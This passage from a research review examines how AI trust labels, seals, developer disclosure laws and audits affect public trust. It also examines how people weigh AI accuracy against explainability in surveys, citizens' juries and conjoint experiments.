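Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people advertisements for invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some of the advertisements carried a traffic-light label that rated the product's trustworthiness from low to high. The higher the rating, the more people trusted the product, the more willing they were to use it, and the more they thought it was worth. They responded to products with no label much as they did to those with a middling rating.

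That habit helps companies with something to hide, because a product that would earn the lowest rating does better with none. This is a good argument for making ratings compulsory. But people followed the ratings even though the products didn't exist, so a generous or dishonest certifier could probably produce the same rise in trust. The ratings also didn't change people's opinion of the brand, so even a successful product label may do little for trust in the company.

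Evidence on simpler seals, which a product either has or lacks, is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites some studies in which labels had no effect and others in which seals on shopping websites raised trust and eased users' worries. One explanation is that a seal's effect depends on whether people trust its issuer. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals made no general difference to trust in an AI system but increased it among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted seals for verification, a mathematical check of a system, more than any other kind, although they understood them least. A responsible authority was also one of the two main sources of trust in the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), along with personal experience of using a system. One interviewee wanted something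 centralised so that companies couldn't each make up their own label.

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by the government. This is a policy preference, and people who support audits may still distrust a company that passes one. The Illinois audits haven't begun, so there is no record yet of how the public responds to a real one.

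### When people learn how good a system is

The experiment closest to the hospital's choice is *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market with ten AI systems, some of them bad. Over ten rounds, participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could answer for themselves or delegate the decision to a system of their choice. Every system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score and some saw only accuracy. In the version of the market with the largest number of bad systems, another group saw both.

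In a study by Erlei and colleagues, people who saw no scores delegated to AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were. Seeing the accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones, but it didn't change how often they delegated. If the study had measured trust only by how much people relied on AI, it would have found no effect from the scores.

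People who saw both scores avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They therefore earned about 20% less than they could have by always delegating. Full information made people more selective, but they still relied too little on good systems. The study used invented systems, low stakes and scores that were accurate by design, whereas a real developer might inflate its scores.

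### The missing experiments on developers

None of these experiments tests the disclosures that California, New York and Illinois require. No participant read a frontier AI framework or a summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment, or learned that a company had reported an incident. Direct tests of these disclosures are hard to find, although the laws' supporters make confident claims about their effect on trust. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), for example, makes the plausible prediction that developers who disclose how they use their models in-house "can establish greater trust" than developers who provide no information.

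*What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports a field experiment with model cards that comes closest to testing developers' documents. Researchers wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 Hugging Face models that had little or no documentation, and compared how much people used the models before and after. The experiment measured use rather than trust, however, and the researchers say that larger samples could give more conclusive results. The users were also people who choose models to download, so they are a poor guide to the general public.

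Survey evidence looks more favourable to the laws. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence in the companies that develop it and in the adequacy of the rules. Lucau and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.62 for this confidence, compared with 0.23 for perceived benefits and 0.11 for knowledge and training. But confidence in AI companies is very close to trust in AI, so a strong link between them is unsurprising. People who already like AI may also be more inclined to think its rules are adequate, and a person can be confident in rules without having seen anything a company has disclosed.

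Lucau and colleagues' comparison of Denmark and Romania adds to the doubt. In 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their parliament, but only 25% of Romanians did. Yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale, and rated its safeguards as more adequate. Two countries can't settle much, but public trust in the authorities doesn't automatically extend to the technology they regulate.

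American trends show no sign of an early effect from SB 53. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses that use AI had fallen slightly by May 2026, a few months after the law took effect. This is weak evidence against the law, since most Americans have probably never heard of it and much else happened in AI that year.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take two companies, one with strict, specific safety commitments and one with vague ones, and show randomly chosen groups nothing, a company's own summary, or the same summary with an auditor's verdict. They would then ask how willing people were to rely on each company. To detect a rise in trust from 27% to 32% with the usual 80% chance of success, they would need about

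7.84 × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 0.05² ≈ 1,300

people in each group. That is many more than most of these experiments had, but an ordinary polling company could recruit them.

### Why disclosure can work in either direction

Disclosure sometimes works as a warning. Readers become more careful when a notice on a news article suggests that they need to know something. Safety documents could have the same effect. A framework's section on biological weapons might alarm someone who had never connected them with chatbots, however good the safeguards it describes.

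Disclosure can also make a company look honest. In the news experiment, 17 of the 34 participants said they would think well of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI, because it would seem transparent. Schilke thinks disclosure had a similar benefit in his experiments, but that the penalty for what people reveal can outweigh it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) makes a similar point about incidents, noting that the company that reports one gets the bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the report benefits.

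Disclosure makes a company look honest only if the company had a choice. If only honest firms publish their incidents, publishing is evidence of honesty. Once a law makes every firm publish, publishing shows only that a firm obeys the law, and readers have to judge the content. Mandatory disclosure could therefore provide more information than voluntary disclosure but earn companies less goodwill. Even voluntary disclosure doesn't seem to earn them much. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, concludes that companies that disclose these risks "gain little credit for it" and may invite criticism, because so few others disclose them.

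A document can reassure people who never read it. Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the notice at the top of each article before starting, but six of the 40 missed or skipped at least one. Some participants compared the longer notices to the cookie messages that people accept without reading. A frontier AI framework is far longer than either, and most people would at best hear that a company has one. A vague framework can therefore reassure them as well as a strict one.

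Disclosure may even make conduct worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins that they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than guessers who were not told about the incentive.

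The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. They may also have felt that a fair warning entitled them to give biased advice, which psychologists call moral licensing. Similarly, a developer's managers might feel freer to release a model despite a known risk if they had published a framework that allows it, because nobody could say they had hidden the risk.

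By contrast, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. The results probably differ because the advisers disclosed a motive, which looked no worse if they exaggerated, whereas a mine that became more dangerous would have had to report more injuries. If so, requiring developers to publish incidents should discipline them more than requiring them to publish policies. SB 53, however, keeps the incident reports confidential.

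### When lower trust is a good result

If a company has been hiding poor safety practices, trust in it should fall when a disclosure law exposes them, and that fall would show the law is working. The right measure of such a law is calibration, or how closely people's trust in a company matches the trust it deserves. Average trust can move in the opposite direction from calibration, as this table illustrates with invented figures.

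| Share of people who trust the company | Careful company | Careless company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After disclosures that reassure but don't inform | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After disclosures that tell the companies apart | 55% | 15% | 35% |

The uninformative disclosures would score best in a survey that measured only trust in AI companies in general. *Conditional Values* (2026), a paper on attitudes to AI, cites the political scientists Busuioc and Maggetti among those who reject maximum trust as a goal for this reason and want governments to aim for trust based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness.

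Disclosure can also lower trust without improving calibration. Prajod and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them. The label did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones. People rated the labelled headlines lower partly because they took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. Another study they cite found that readers penalised AI articles less when the articles listed their sources, which gave readers something to judge besides the label.

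The disclosure penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments is harder to defend. Suppose two designers use AI in the same way and produce equally good work, but only one admits using it. Clients will trust that designer less. They may be right to adjust their view of how much effort went into the design, but they now place more trust in the designer who hid the AI use, so disclosure has made their relative trust in the two less accurate. A rule requiring both designers to disclose would remove the unfairness, if it were enforced.

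Some labels are still useful because people may not recognize AI writing without them. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked people whether a human or an AI had written a piece of health advice. They found little evidence that people could tell, even after training or with personal experience of the condition. Readers who want to treat AI advice differently therefore need someone to identify it for them. In the news experiment, people paid to see an article's source more often when it carried a notice of AI involvement. Most said they did so out of interest in the topic, but readers should check sources when they are unsure how reliable a writer is, whatever the effect on average trust scores.

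For frontier developers, too, the sensible test of a disclosure law is whether it widens the gap in public trust between careful and careless companies. Legislators who instead promise that transparency will increase trust overall can keep that promise only if most companies turn out to deserve more trust than they have now.

### Readers who act for the public

Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that experts, journalists and regulators will read safety frameworks, and that the public will rely on them rather than read the frameworks itself. Similarly, many diners who don't inspect a restaurant's kitchen will notice a bad hygiene grade in its window. Erlei and colleagues cite research which found that displaying such grades prominently improved restaurants' practices and shifted customers towards the cleaner ones.

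The best answer to the discouraging experiments is that disclosure can build trust through intermediaries, since most of the experiments tested how ordinary people react to a disclosure that they read themselves. This also fits the finding that a seal works when people trust its issuer. But for this to work, intermediaries must read the documents, be able to judge them and report honestly, and the public must hear from them and know which of them to believe. Trust in the intermediary must therefore be calibrated too. Given Americans' low confidence in the government on AI, a respected independent body might reassure more of them than a government agency would. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes independent certification partly because companies can scale back their own safety work when priorities change, with little sign of it to outsiders.

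Hygiene grades also depend on someone inspecting the kitchen, which experts can't do by reading a framework. Das and colleagues read every entry in the Canadian register, as defenders hope expert readers will, and listed what it left out.

Intermediaries who do their job well will often lower trust. Journalists report failures more readily than uneventful years, and a watchdog that checks a company's promises publishes the broken ones, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. A simple grade avoids some of this bias because good performers get one too, but grading has its own risks. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards for healthcare led some providers to select their patients. A surgeon can improve a published survival rate by turning away the sickest patients, and a developer graded on incidents could improve its record by looking less hard for them.

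Experts can still make AI safer without changing how the public feels about it. *Whose Risks Count?* also cites a case in which independent auditors published the gaps in several AI systems' error rates, and the providers then narrowed them. The people on whom those systems made mistakes benefited, though few of them are likely to have read the audit.

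## What people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

In experiments on disclosure, researchers usually give participants an explanation or a notice and measure how their trust changes. Participants don't have to accept a less accurate system to get the explanation. The philosophical case for relying on proven results assumes that people sometimes have to choose between accuracy and explanation, and several research teams have asked the public which it would choose.

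### Important until it costs accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest direct comparison of accuracy and explanation, from seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The typical rating was 4 out of 5, with parole reviews at 5 and organising photographs at 2. Ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only advised a human.

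Representative samples in the two countries then gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. People rated explanations about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points more important when the AI allocated something scarce. Another study varied stakes and scarcity separately, for example by making a vaccine plentiful or hard to get, and high stakes and scarcity each still raised the ratings.

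The researchers tested whether people want explanations only because they expect AI to make mistakes. They asked 261 Americans about models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. Respondents rated explanations as only slightly less important as accuracy rose, and the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level.

In the last two studies, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. Zero meant indifference, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative American sample of 1,344. The preference for accuracy was slightly stronger when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that made people value explanations most. These results are compatible because someone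 with a lot to lose has more reason to want both.

### What the slider measured

One end of the slider represented an AI that explains itself but is not at all accurate, which would be useless. A hospital is more likely to choose between systems whose accuracy differs by a few percentage points. Someone who would give up two percentage points of accuracy for an explanation, but not ten, had no obvious place to put the marker. The average of −0.32 therefore shows which way people lean, but not how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

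Opinions also varied widely. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the average answer was only about a quarter of that from indifference, so many people probably favored explanation over accuracy.

Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have favoured accuracy by defining it as making fewer "mistakes". The instructions described explainability only as understanding how the AI decides, without mentioning that a person might need an explanation to challenge a mistake. Participants also read that more accurate AI is often less explainable in practice. Rudin disputes this trade-off for much of the data that institutions keep in tables.

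The effects of stakes and scarcity are much less certain than the overall preference. In the smaller trade-off study, each person saw every combination of high and low stakes and scarcity, which made the differences hard to miss. In the larger one, each person saw only one combination, and the standardised effects were 0.06 for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity, well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. In a further experiment, where participants weren't told that stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity had no significant effect.

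### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, 36 members of the public spent five days on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, considering whether accuracy or explanation matters more in AI decisions when the two conflict. They heard experts argue for each. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, helped commission the juries to inform its guidance on AI decisions.

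Jurors chose among three imaginary systems in four settings. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes:

| Setting | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
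| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors seem to have considered what the affected person could do with an explanation. A rejected applicant could use it to improve or to challenge the decision, and an offender could learn what to work on. A stroke patient needs treatment quickly and can get the explanation later. High stakes can't explain the jurors' choices, because a prosecution can change someone's life as much as an illness can.

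Some jurors also doubted that accuracy meant much outside medicine. They didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job, and one wrote that AI couldn't judge something as abstract as the potential to reoffend. An accuracy score of 95% is less informative when people disagree about what counts as a right answer.

Part of the pattern also makes sense if the aim is to leave as few people as possible with a wrong decision. Per 1,000 decisions, the most accurate system makes 50 mistakes and the middle one makes 150. If nobody can correct an unexplained mistake, the middle system leaves fewer wrong decisions in place only when explanations help people overturn more than 100 of its 150 mistakes. That is unrealistic in a stroke ward and would be difficult even for job applications. The 20 jurors who chose the middle system for recruitment probably valued explanations for other reasons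 too, such as useful feedback.

The contrast between medicine and the other settings may be partly due to the witnesses jurors heard. In the medical cases, these included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from anyone who had lost a job or faced prosecution. The recruitment result also differed between the juries, with 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors choosing the middle system and the Manchester jurors splitting evenly among all three.

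The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) also acknowledges that the choice between accuracy and explanation may have been a false dichotomy, that the juries arguably heard too much about accuracy, and that they heard nothing about how robust the systems were. The questions may have led jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. Some industry representatives who discussed the findings wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis.

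No juror wanted explanations in every context, and only one wanted them from an AI where a human wouldn't normally give any. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set rules for each field rather than create a universal right to an explanation. The ICO guidance that followed, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

### How much weight an explanation carries

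In a conjoint study, researchers ask people to choose between imaginary products with varying features, then estimate from many such choices how much each feature counted. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) did this for medical AI with 1,027 Danes. Having a doctor responsible for the final decision carried 46.8% of the weight and explanation 27.3%, but performance only 6.6%. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with 596 people in Singapore and found weights of 31.5%, 27.7% and about 9%, respectively.

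The apparent contradiction between these results and those of Nussberger and colleagues probably comes from the options people were offered. A feature's weight depends on the gap between its best and worst versions. In the Danish study, explanations ranged from none to as good as a doctor's, a gap of 1.94 on the study's preference scale. Performance ranged only from as good as a doctor's to significantly better, a gap of 0.59. Ploug and colleagues agree that performance would probably have counted for more if some systems had been worse than doctors. Their study suggests that once an AI performs as well as a doctor, people would rather have an explanation than better performance.

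Results differed in a US study that tested a wider range of AI performance. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that people chose it.

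| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
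| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

People in choice experiments usually put performance first. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 such experiments and reports that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings. One of the experiments, from 2025, asked 957 people in China about health chatbots. Effectiveness outranked explainability there too, although people would pay most for very practical information, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

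Some of these experiments estimated how much people would pay for each feature. In another Chinese study, people would pay about 24 yuan ($3.39) for results that were 100% rather than 60% specific to their symptoms, but less than one yuan for wording of average difficulty rather than difficult wording. But readable wording is only part of an explanation, and these prices also depend on the range of options. The review gives only the highest and lowest prices from each study, and explanation had neither the highest nor the lowest price in any of the eight studies that used money.

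Bracic and colleagues tested information about who had checked the AI and what data it had learned from, rather than explanations. This information is much closer to developer transparency. People liked an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients no less than one that came with no information about its data. Since they preferred an AI trained on representative data, they seem to have treated missing information as a bad sign. In Pfeuffer's experiment with product labels, by contrast, people treated an unlabelled product much like a middling one. The difference may be that Bracic and colleagues printed "No information received" in place of the missing answer. If so, a standard disclosure form that shows which questions were left unanswered could make companies lose more public support when they withhold information.

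### Explanations as a way to check accuracy

Many users want transparency because it helps them judge accuracy, whereas trade-off studies treat accuracy and explanation as separate benefits. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups most often wanted to trust that the output was true and to know that their data was private. In a follow-up discussion, one user wanted sources "so that we can make sure that the information is accurate".

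The researchers asked users to imagine asking a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours, and to choose the three kinds of extra information that would help most. Most users chose sources (74%) and an explanation of how the chatbot had reached its answer (66%). Fewer chose a statement of what the system shouldn't be used for (44%) or a confidence score (39%). Only 9% chose reports comparing the system with others, and 4% chose independent audits.

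When asked in general, users rated every kind of transparency as important, including audits. But a person with a headache needs to know whether to believe one answer, and a source she can open helps more with that than an audit of the whole system. Audits may matter more when someone is choosing which system to use. The people building AI products, whose scenario involved that choice, picked audits more often (13%). Many people may also never have seen an audit, since 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether the AI tool they had in mind came with one.

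The confidence score is a less reliable check on accuracy than it looks. In the headache scenario, the chatbot gave its answer a confidence score of 96%. That score is useful only if about 96% of the answers that receive it are right, which a user can't tell from a single conversation. Someone would have to test the chatbot on many questions with known answers and publish the result.

The sample was not representative, because the researchers recruited people online and through their own contacts, and about a third of respondents lived in South Africa. The survey also didn't ask people to choose between accuracy and transparency. Still, it suggests that some people ask for explanations because they want evidence that the system is accurate. More testing might provide that evidence without making the system easier to understand.

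### Accurate by assumption

All these results are about what people say they would choose. None of the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' review compared stated preferences with real decisions, and many people who say they distrust AI use it anyway. Participants also chose before knowing how the decision would turn out, when accuracy is attractive because it improves everyone's chances. After a bad result, the same person may care more about the reasons, as students with disappointing grades did in Kizilcec's experiment.

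The trade-off studies also concern interpretability, not what companies publish about themselves. Publishing that information doesn't make a system less accurate, so someone who moves the slider all the way to accuracy hasn't rejected developer transparency. She has especially good reason to want to know where the accuracy figure came from, because she is relying on it entirely.

The researchers gave participants an accuracy figure for each system, and participants had no reason to doubt it. This is a sensible way to find out what people value, but it shows only that people would accept an unexplained system if they knew it was accurate. A patient who reads the same figure on a company's website has to decide whether to believe it, and most Americans in Pew's survey had little or no confidence in companies on AI. Bracic and colleagues say we don't yet know whether patients would trust such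 information.

For the same reason, the study's figures of 32.5 points for performance and 11.1 for FDA approval can't show that people care three times as much about performance. Approval matters to patients largely as evidence that a product works. Participants who already knew that an AI was better than a specialist needed less of that evidence, so the study probably understates how much approval would matter to someone who had only the developer's claims.

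Researchers could test this by keeping the design the same and varying who supplies the performance figure: the developer, the hospital or the FDA. If people chose the AI just as often when the figure came from the developer, that would be good evidence that they accept companies' own scores. Whether they should accept them would still depend on how often those scores are accurate.
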